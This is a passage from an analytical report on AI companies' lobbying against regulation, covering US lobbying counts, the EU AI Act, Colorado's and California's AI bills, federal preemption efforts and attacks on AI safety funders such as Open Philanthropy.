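Companies could use all of these methods against a rule that no safety funder had been involved with. The study is limited evidence of their motives, because the researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. A sceptic might also discount it because Wei was a fellow at RAND, a think tank that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. But its findings do not all favour one side. Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured US AI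 policy, although many worried about its influence. Their most common fear was weak regulation or none, and Wei and colleagues count a poor federal law that overrides state laws as a possible form of capture.

### How much companies lobby on AI

Federal lobbyists in the United States must report their clients and the subjects they lobby on, so researchers can count how many organisations mention AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has done so twice. For the first count, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) searched for AI and related subjects such as self-driving vehicles. The 2026 count added data centres, so its figures for the same years are slightly higher.

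| Year | Organisations, Cheng and Tanglis | Organisations, Tanglis and O’Grady | Share of all federal lobbyists who worked on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 270 | | |
| 2020 | 297 | 315 | 11% |
| 2021 | 262 | 283 | 10% |
| 2022 | 272 | 304 | 11% |
| 2023 | 566 | 594 | 17% |
| 2024 | | 821 | 24% |
| 2025 | | 1,024 | 26% |

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counts fewer organisations but finds a similar rise. Its totals were 458 for 2023 and 648 for 2024, according to Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and 774 for 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, a reprint of an OpenSecrets article.

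Spending is harder to measure because lobbyists do not have to break down their income by subject. The organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying that year, but that total covers all subjects, including taxes and defence contracts. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025.

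OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 per cent from a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Not all of this money was spent against regulation. The $7.5 million includes Anthropic's spending, although an advocate for AI rules told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million, more than OpenAI's $2.22 million. The counts also include universities that lobbied for a national AI research infrastructure, the American Civil Liberties Union, which lobbied on bills that would regulate AI, and defence contractors that wanted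 orders. Some of the growth also comes from relabelling. The head of Chamber of Progress told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had done technology lobbying had probably rebranded as an AI lobbyist.

### Before and after October 2023

The donors first drew wide press attention in October 2023, with reports about the Open Philanthropy-funded fellows working in Congress. Most of the sharp rise in AI lobbying came earlier, so the publicity does not explain it. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* counts 129 organisations lobbying on AI in the first quarter of 2023, 235 in the second and 323 in the third.

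The number of organisations rose by 95 per cent in 2023, 38 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2025, according to Tanglis and O'Grady's 2026 count.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes this comparison much less informative than it looks. The release explains the 2023 rise in lobbying at least as well as any policy campaign does, because it gave hospitals, banks and film studios a reason to care about AI law in the same few months. The effect of such a large shock was also bound to fade, so growth might have slowed even more in 2024 without the publicity about the donors. President Biden also signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, within weeks of the press reports. Cheng and Tanglis attribute the increase in lobbying to both the technology and the order.

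The donors were already active before October 2023. Safety groups had published their statements on extinction risk and a pause, and Open Philanthropy was quickly increasing its policy grants. The comparison therefore tests only whether publicity about the funders brought more organisations into lobbying, and there is no sign that it did. The publicity could still have made existing opponents fight harder, which a count of organisations would miss.

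### Ideology and party

Some opposition is ideological and has little to do with profit or the donors. Two experts told Wei and colleagues that current arguments against AI rules extend a libertarian view of technology that dates from at least the 1990s. On this view, people should be free to invent without asking permission, and anyone who wants to stop them bears the burden of proof. Someone who believes this will dislike a licence for frontier models as much as a licence for anything else.

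Republican politicians had a partisan reason as well. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Later that year, an AI safety advocate who had been talking with Republican congressional staff said the party's opposition came mostly from a general hostility to regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. The staff were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

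This is one person's impression, and staff may be polite to a visitor whose cause they oppose. If it is right, many Republicans had no settled objection to frontier rules and could have followed the White House's lead for or against them.

The advocate partly blamed the safety movement for pushing an executive order that only one party supported, and said the movement should have endorsed only bills with sponsors from both parties. Another participant in the discussion defended the order, arguing that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon and that companies required to report their models' dangers have a strong incentive to reduce them.

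The partisan motive also has a link to the donors. OpenSecrets cites a Politico report that RAND, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, had a significant role in drafting the order's reporting and security requirements. Republicans who opposed the order because it was Biden's may never have heard of Open Philanthropy, but they were opposing requirements that its grantee had reportedly helped write.

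## Industry campaigns against AI rules that safety funders did not sponsor

Governments have proposed many AI rules without the involvement of safety donors, and the industry's response to them helps show how it would behave without those donors. The proposals addressed biased hiring software, chatbots that befriend children, and automated firing decisions. Companies fought several of the best-known ones, in some cases starting years before the donors became a political issue.

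### What companies told the EU in 2020

The European Commission, which drafts European Union (EU) laws, published a policy paper on AI in February 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and invited comments until June. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 of the 1,216 replies, leaving out those from anonymous respondents, private citizens and organisations without a base in the EU. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505.

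Respondents to the questionnaire rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and safety risks, and six possible legal requirements, such as record-keeping, human oversight and clear liability rules. The scale ran from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning "very important". The researchers averaged each set of six ratings.

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
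| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses accepted that there should be rules but wanted lighter ones than everyone else. Technology firms scored 4.06 on strictness and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Businesses from countries with the strongest commercial AI sectors supported strict requirements less (about 4.1) than those from countries with the weakest (about 4.4), as one would expect if commercial interest shaped their answers.

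The written comments contain arguments that later became familiar in American disputes. One trade association warned that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation" and raise the cost of development. The association was responding to a possible legal rule, and the donors were not part of the debate at the time.

The scores probably understate how much businesses disliked the idea of regulation, since companies tend to sound more favourable in public than in private. Also, a questionnaire measures opinions, whereas the dispute over the donors is mostly about how hard companies fight regulation.

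### OpenAI, Google and Mistral against the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would regulate AI mainly by use, banning a few uses and imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring or policing. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, since a customer can use the same model to write poems or rank job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that built the model or the one that applied it to a risky task.

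OpenAI was lobbying on the EU's AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In June 2022, three of its employees met European Commission officials and raised the worry that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023) obtained through freedom of information requests and reported on in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. It opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if people might mistake their text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

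The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out, and an expert at the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI said it had commented because policymakers asked it to. Microsoft and Google had been making similar arguments, so it is hard to tell which company, if any, influenced the result. OpenAI had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy a few years earlier, but it still lobbied much as its larger competitors did.

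In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, blames lobbying for the fact that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both postponed the question of general-purpose AI, which ChatGPT then reopened. The group has also published the most detailed counts of meetings about AI. According to its *Byte by byte* (2023), members of the Parliament recorded 277 such meetings from January to mid-October 2023, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, 84 of them with industry. The Parliament's busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when its lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

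The group wants stricter rules and sorted the lobbyists into categories itself, but its data on meetings comes from public registers. Its other headline figure, a rise in the technology sector's EU lobbying budget from €97 million to €113 million, is weaker evidence of lobbying on the AI Act because that budget covers lobbying on every subject.

Companies sent national governments position papers stating what they wanted. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

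In October 2023, EU negotiators considered a tier for "very capable" models that would have required their developers to undergo regular outside vetting. A think tank estimated that about ten providers would fall into it. This was the closest the EU came to debating an American-style frontier rule. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier, while Microsoft preferred that the Act cover only the most capable models, which would have exempted all others.

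European start-ups and their governments then took over much of the opposition. About 150 companies had signed an open letter that June warning of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped organise the letter. He advised Mistral AI, a French start-up that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly pushed against any regulation of these models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy also funds AI safety research, was a major investor in Mistral.

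Negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act in December 2023. The industry had weakened the rules for general-purpose models but had not removed them. Developers must document these models and summarise their training data, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce risks.

### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

Safety philanthropy had some role in the EU case. The Future of Life Institute, whose backers besides Musk include Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, just as discussion of the Act began. Its team of three worked on general-purpose AI and on a wider ban on manipulative systems. NEWS.am, an Armenian news site summarising a Politico report, credits the institute with influencing some of the most controversial parts of the Act and says Google and Microsoft were on the losing side of its arguments.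 In July 2023, the institute asked the Act's negotiators to close loopholes that would let developers of general-purpose AI escape regulation by declaring that customers should not use their systems for high-risk purposes (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

Companies fought hardest against the part of the EU AI Act that a safety-funded institute had worked on. If the institute helped put general-purpose models into the text, safety funding may account for some of the EU opposition by having shaped the rules companies objected to.

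But demand for rules on general-purpose AI also came from people who had little sympathy for the safety donors. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of effective altruism, co-wrote it, and more than 50 people and organisations signed it. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk helped the large technology companies by distracting from harms AI was already causing. Given the press coverage of ChatGPT, the Parliament would very probably have written some rule for such models without a three-person office in Brussels, though that office's influence on the details is harder to rule out.

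Lobbying continued after the Act became law. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that companies pressed the Commission to soften a code of practice meant to help developers comply, and that the US government's mission to the EU also objected to it. In January 2026 campaigners claimed that the Digital Omnibus, a package loosening several EU digital laws, matched the industry's requests (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, 2026). Such a match is weaker evidence than the OpenAI documents, since the Commission had its own worries about European competitiveness.

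### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado enacted the first comprehensive US state law on AI, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It addressed algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. The law covered decisions about jobs, education, housing, medical care, insurance, legal services and banking. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination and report cases to the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering them.

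The bill's main sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate. He worked from ideas that legislators in several states, especially Connecticut, had developed together, and consumer groups supported him. The bill came out of civil rights and consumer protection law, and no major safety funder had a visible role in it.

Colorado's AI law met immediate opposition from well beyond the technology industry. *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (Colorado Politics, 2026) describes complaints from small businesses, schools and hospitals that the law would punish them for bias in software they had merely installed, even if the bias came from an open-source system. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill reluctantly and asked legislators to address the industry's fears. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state Senate,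 said the law gave the impression "that Colorado is not open for business", according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that attempts to amend Colorado's law failed in the 2025 session. In August 2025 the legislature postponed enforcement from 1 February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported. A working group convened by Governor Polis agreed on a replacement in March 2026. The group's negotiators included venture capitalists and consumer groups, and a partner in a venture capital firm acted as go-between.

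In April 2026 Musk's xAI sued to stop enforcement of Colorado's original AI law. The federal government moved to join the case, its first such move against a state AI law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement temporarily. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* suggests that the lawsuit and federal pressure probably prompted the replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May. The dates only partly support this, since the working group had announced its framework a month before xAI sued. Two years of local lobbying seem to have been the main cause, though federal pressure may have made legislators act faster.

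The new law, SB 26-189, drops the compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, but companies must still tell people when automated tools influence an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, keep records for three years and offer human review (National Law Review, *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

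Industry has kept lobbying even over the lighter law. Technology, banking and other business groups have asked Colorado's attorney general to revisit his draft rules and complained about the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. His hearing on the rules is on 26 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

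Musk has funded the Future of Life Institute and supported SB 1047, yet his company went to court against a bias law that has no evident link to the safety movement. This suggests that attitudes to safety donors don't fully explain attitudes to AI rules.

### California's bills on children and work

AB 1064, a bill by Democratic state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have restricted companion chatbots for minors. Its best-known backer was Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about children's media and lobbies on child safety. The bill did not address catastrophic risk, and safety funders were not among its leading sponsors. Many organisations endorsed it, possibly including some that receive money from safety funders.

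Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations lobbied against California's AB 1064. The blogger thezvi's *AI #138 Part 2* quotes figures that the reporter Cristiano Lima-Strong took from advertising and lobbying records. In three months, one group spent over $50,000 on more than 90 digital ads about California politics. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, and others urged legislators to "stand with Little Tech", the slogan Andreessen Horowitz uses for start-ups. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads warning that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation. TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the state in the first half of 2025, and two smaller groups reported $100,000 between them. Those sums covered many bills.

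Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying it might unintentionally stop minors from using AI tools at all. He signed a weaker bill, SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have procedures for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and to remind young users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Some companies found SB 243 acceptable, and others opposed both bills.

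The industry's objection to AB 1064 had some merit. The bill would have required that chatbots for minors not be "foreseeably capable" of faults including sycophancy, defined as putting validation before accuracy. thezvi, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI and usually has little patience for industry lobbyists, concluded that this standard might be impossible to meet and the lobbyists seemed to be right. Any badly drafted bill will meet some resistance because of its flaws, and it would be a mistake to blame that resistance on greed or on the donors.

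SB 7, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems for employment decisions, and barred them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. California's labour federation sponsored it. Unions are funded mainly by their members' dues, and their concern was how managers would use these systems, not extinction risk, so the bill is a clear example of AI regulation that did not depend on safety philanthropy. The California Chamber of Commerce and other employers' groups opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless software, but in September 2026 he signed a law on automated decisions at work.

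### The campaign for federal preemption

Fighting bills one state at a time is slow, and a company that defeats a bill in California may lose in New York. Federal preemption would override state laws across the country at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money.

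Technology companies and investors supported the moratorium, and David Sacks promoted it from the White House. Supporters said that start-ups could not follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents included many Republican governors and state attorneys general, child-safety groups, and musicians who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

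A second attempt later that year also failed in Congress. Energy Daily calls preemption the industry's top legislative priority and reports that OpenAI is pushing for it. In December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress and ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law on discrimination.

In 2026, Trump officials pressed Republican state legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would impose safety and transparency requirements on AI companies, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Platformer columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought a moratorium had become even less likely after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and the White House began discussing government reviews of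 new models.

When the Senate voted on the moratorium, none of the existing state laws it would have blocked was a frontier safety law, the kind with ties to safety funders. Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047 and had not yet signed SB 53, and New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

A broader count gives a similar result. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. If we add SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which came later in the year, frontier laws make up about 2 per cent of the total. Many of the 100 only set up study groups or governed the state's own use of AI, and the moratorium would have left those alone. If it had blocked only 20 of the 100 along with the two frontier laws, those two would have made up about 9 per cent of the laws at risk.

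These figures leave out weaker ties to safety funders. The Future of Life Institute campaigned against deepfakes in 2024, so safety money may have helped pass a few of the deepfake laws. Nobody seems to have traced the funding behind every state AI law. But most of these laws concern deepfakes, children, elections, health care or discrimination, issues on which parents' groups, unions, police, actors and civil rights organisations were already demanding action.

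Safety donors could have been a large part of the motive for preemption even if they backed only a small share of existing laws. A ten-year ban would also have blocked future laws, and a company that feared a successor to SB 1047 could have supported it for that reason alone. The Nebraska and Tennessee bills also look much more like the laws that safety groups promote than Colorado's law does. Preemption probably had several kinds of supporters, from employers who disliked bias audits to AI developers who expected more frontier bills.

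### The cases side by side

| Rule | Who wanted it | Part played by safety funders | Main opponents and their methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2020 consultation | European Commission | Not yet part of the dispute | Business groups, in written comments | Commission proposed a law in 2021 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2022–23 | European Parliament, digital rights groups | Future of Life Institute lobbied for them | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral; meetings, draft amendments, national governments | Weaker rules survived |
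| Colorado SB 24-205 | Democratic legislators, consumer groups | None visible | Businesses, hospitals, schools, investors, xAI; lobbying and a lawsuit | Postponed, then replaced by a narrower law |
| California AB 1064 | Bauer-Kahan, Common Sense Media | Not leading sponsors | Andreessen Horowitz, trade associations; lobbying and advertisements | Vetoed; weaker SB 243 signed |
| California SB 7 | Labour federation | None visible | Employers' groups; lobbying | Vetoed; a later law signed in 2026 |
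| State AI laws in general | Legislatures of both parties | Small share of the laws | AI companies, investors, White House; federal bills, an executive order, pressure on legislators | Moratorium failed; campaign continues |

### How much this says about frontier rules

Companies clearly will spend money and political favours to fight AI rules that have nothing to do with safety donors, so their own resistance in the worked example is well above zero. These cases are less useful for estimating how much resistance a frontier rule would meet, because different people would bear its costs.

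Colorado's law reached thousands of organisations that use AI, including hospitals and school districts. A frontier rule, like the top tier that the EU considered, would reach perhaps ten developers. It should attract fewer opponents, because a hospital has little reason to care whether OpenAI must publish a safety plan. But each opponent may fight harder, because a delayed launch or a ban on publishing model weights threatens its main business, whereas having to notify job applicants does not. By Olson's logic, a group this small would also find it easier to organise.

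Partisanship also complicates the comparison. The Trump administration objected to Colorado's law partly because it believed such laws push developers to treat people differently by race and sex. Rules against catastrophic misuse do not provoke that objection.

The reported lobbying and advertising against AB 1064 came to a few hundred thousand dollars, even counting money spent on other bills, and thezvi remarked on how small the sums were. The super PAC network Leading the Future started with more than $100 million. State lobbying campaigns cost much less than national election campaigns, and AI companies were growing richer by the month, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that safety donors provoked extra hostility. The AI industry also took over the staff and strategy of the cryptocurrency lobby, whose super PAC was Fairshake, according to the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

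The choice of cases also exaggerates how willing the industry is to fight regulation, because newspapers cover contested bills. Many state measures passed in 2025 with little resistance from companies. Companies tend to fight the costly ones, and they often settle for a cheaper version, as they did with Colorado's replacement law and, in some cases, with SB 243.

Finally, the cases after 2023 are not fully independent of the safety donors. TechNet and Chamber of Progress fought SB 1047 the year before they fought AB 1064, a child-safety bill, and could reuse allies and arguments from the first campaign. If the industry learned how to organise in California by fighting safety-backed bills, some of the resistance to AB 1064 may trace back to those bills. The 2020 EU consultation avoids this problem, but the businesses that responded were thinking about hiring software and medical devices, and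 almost none had a frontier model to protect.

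## How safety funding became a target for opponents

Companies that fought Colorado's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models said little about who had funded the campaigns for those measures. In the dispute over frontier rules, opponents have made the funding itself an issue. Since 2023, critics on the left and the right have given several accounts of it, mixing well-documented facts with guesses about motive.

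### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

On 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, Marc Andreessen accused safety advocates in an essay of taking money to spread fear. He said a "hysterical freakout" in Washington had prompted him to write it (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) divided supporters of AI rules into sincere "Baptists" and profit-seeking "bootleggers". He put some safety advocates in the second group, writing that anyone who drew a salary or received grants to "foster AI panic" was "probably a Bootlegger". He later wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers were "paid to be doomers".

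Andreessen named no donor in these passages, but listed universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets as paymasters. One of the links he attached to the accusation led to a grant announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied extinction risks, and another led to Stanford University. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that the Stanford researchers already worked there and had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern. A salary is weak evidence that someone was paid to reach a conclusion, and Andreessen's own firm had a great deal of money in AI.

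Andreessen also compared believers in AI catastrophe to California's cults. So four months before the donors drew wide press attention, a leading opponent had already called safety advocates paid, cultish and useful to a cartel, without naming Open Philanthropy. But he was reacting to concern about AI that safety groups had worked to create, along with people such as Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had left Google that May to warn about the technology.

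### Politico and the Horizon fellows

Andreessen had given no names or sums, but in October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

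Some Horizon fellows worked close to the people writing AI legislation. Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for his AI plans, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks.

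The grants to think tanks were much larger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million in two grants, and almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy. RAND received $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. That September, Matheny joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company.

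Politico had also obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND replied that the plan was unfinished and that funders had no influence over its recommendations.

Much of the criticism came from academics who wanted a different kind of AI regulation. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the donors' worries "speculative science fiction". He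 expected limits on "risky" AI to favour the companies that were already ahead.

### What the fellows' critics could and could not show

Nobody quoted in the article disputed the payments, the placements or the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The donors' critics had weaker support for their claims about secrecy, control and profit.

Fortune (2023) repeated the story in a newsletter and said Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. But Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship in 2021, and Politico took many of the placements from Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a stronger version of the complaint. He thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the source of the money, and he wanted full disclosure. Alstott's request to keep his plan offline also looks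 secretive, though people often circulate unfinished proposals privately.

Critics offered no example of a fellow who had changed the text of a bill. Two Senate offices said the senators made their own decisions. Another said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to a Senate committee said its fellow had worked mainly on a law about semiconductors. Any office would give such answers, and Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. The fellows probably had some influence, since Open Philanthropy had told applicants to expect to help draft legislation, but how much and in which direction is unknown.

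Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that his organisation did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This suggests that the early programme appealed to people with the donor's concerns but did not require applicants to share them.

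The charge that the donors sought profit was the least well supported. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". But Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, and Dustin Moskovitz said that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, then Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that frontier rules would burden rich developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving smaller firms alone. Several experts disputed this, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, saying that it "looks like picking winners", so donors who promoted licences to enrich Anthropic would have been backing a policy that one of its founders had rejected.

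### Start-ups become the victims

By 2025, the best-known version of the story came from people who wanted fewer rules. That October, David Sacks accused Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. In November he described a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires that he accused of spending $1 billion to turn the public against AI.

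Raji and Sacks agreed that rules aimed at catastrophic risks could help the largest companies. Raji wanted legislators to concentrate on the harms AI was already causing, whereas Sacks wanted states to leave the industry alone. Sacks's argument was close to that of Andreessen, who had complained about harm to start-ups and open models before Politico's reporting. So the critics on the left may have made the donors better known without giving the industry a new argument.

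Sacks took some of his evidence from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules or moratoriums. According to Fortune, she traced much of their money to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. This is broadly right, since Coefficient Giving alone supplies most of the field's money.

Safety donors could also plausibly have spent a total of $1 billion on AI by the end of 2025. The earlier Coefficient Giving figures add up to about $850 million by then. But those grants paid for technical research and training as well as advocacy, and a grant to study how models deceive their users is hard to describe as part of a publicity campaign.

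Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried as a backer of the network. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Bankman-Fried could not have paid for the campaigns of the next three years, though some groups he had supported may still have been active.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made a more political complaint in the same weeks, arguing that the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry at losing influence (Fortune, 2025). He also called safety advocates out of touch and urged them to talk to people who use and sell AI, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

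Krishnan was right about the movement's politics. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of effective altruists in a 2024 survey described themselves as left-leaning. The safety movement had also backed an executive order that only one party supported. But the claim that advocates were angry about losing influence is a guess, and many of them held the same views about AI before they had any influence. Krishnan had interests too. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks people who move between business and government, lists the executive order against state AI laws among the policies he helped draft before leaving the White House in June 2026.

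### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also looked for a hidden funder, but it suspected Elon Musk, who was suing the company. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53.

In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, said OpenAI's critics were not part of a Musk-led conspiracy, since much of the safety community also criticized Musk's company xAI. He thought OpenAI wanted "to silence critics, to intimidate them", and to discourage other nonprofits. A company in a lawsuit may have an ordinary reason to ask its critics whether its opponent is paying them. But answering a subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit, so a subpoena can discourage criticism whatever the reason for it.

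Musk's links to the safety movement made OpenAI's suspicion understandable, but they did not show that he directed anyone. The billionaire-backed funder that worried OpenAI was not Open Philanthropy, which had once funded OpenAI. The episode suggests that a company under criticism will look for a rich backer even when Moskovitz is not the obvious candidate.

### The attack on Humans First

Humans First, a campaign group, began as a bipartisan project to mobilise people against uncontrolled AI development. In March 2026 dozens of people met in a church hall in New York. Half an hour in, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. He was sharing a blog post by Jordan Schachtel that claimed effective altruists had infiltrated the conservative right.

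The group's conservative members had strong credentials. Amy Kremer had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the events of 6 January 2021 in Washington. Joe Allen had covered AI for the podcast of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. In April Kremer became the group's chair. Humans First announced that it would work only with conservative activists and that its progressive staff would form their own organisation. Schachtel's site, The Dossier, presented this as an admission that the original coalition had been fake. The split could equally have been an attempt to protect the group from the attack by making it plainly conservative.

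Safety money helped start Humans First. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites a Fox News review of incorporation records, which list staff from the Center for AI Safety as the group's first employees. NBC News had already reported that the centre lent Humans First its start-up money. The Dossier says that Coefficient Giving has given the centre more than $12 million, and it complains in another article that the Humans First website did not name the founders. People joining what looked like a grassroots conservative movement might reasonably have wanted to know all this.

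Some of the attackers' other claims went well beyond the records. The Dossier wrote that Humans First staff were in effect paid to deliver a message "drafted by those leftist donors", but it gave only grant totals and no evidence that any donor had drafted or approved anything. Townhall described a network of Green Party figures behind the group, citing protests near Chicago that a Green Party chapter and a congressional candidate affiliated with the party had organised. This shows that left-wing opponents of data centres joined the protests, which is unsurprising in a local land-use dispute.

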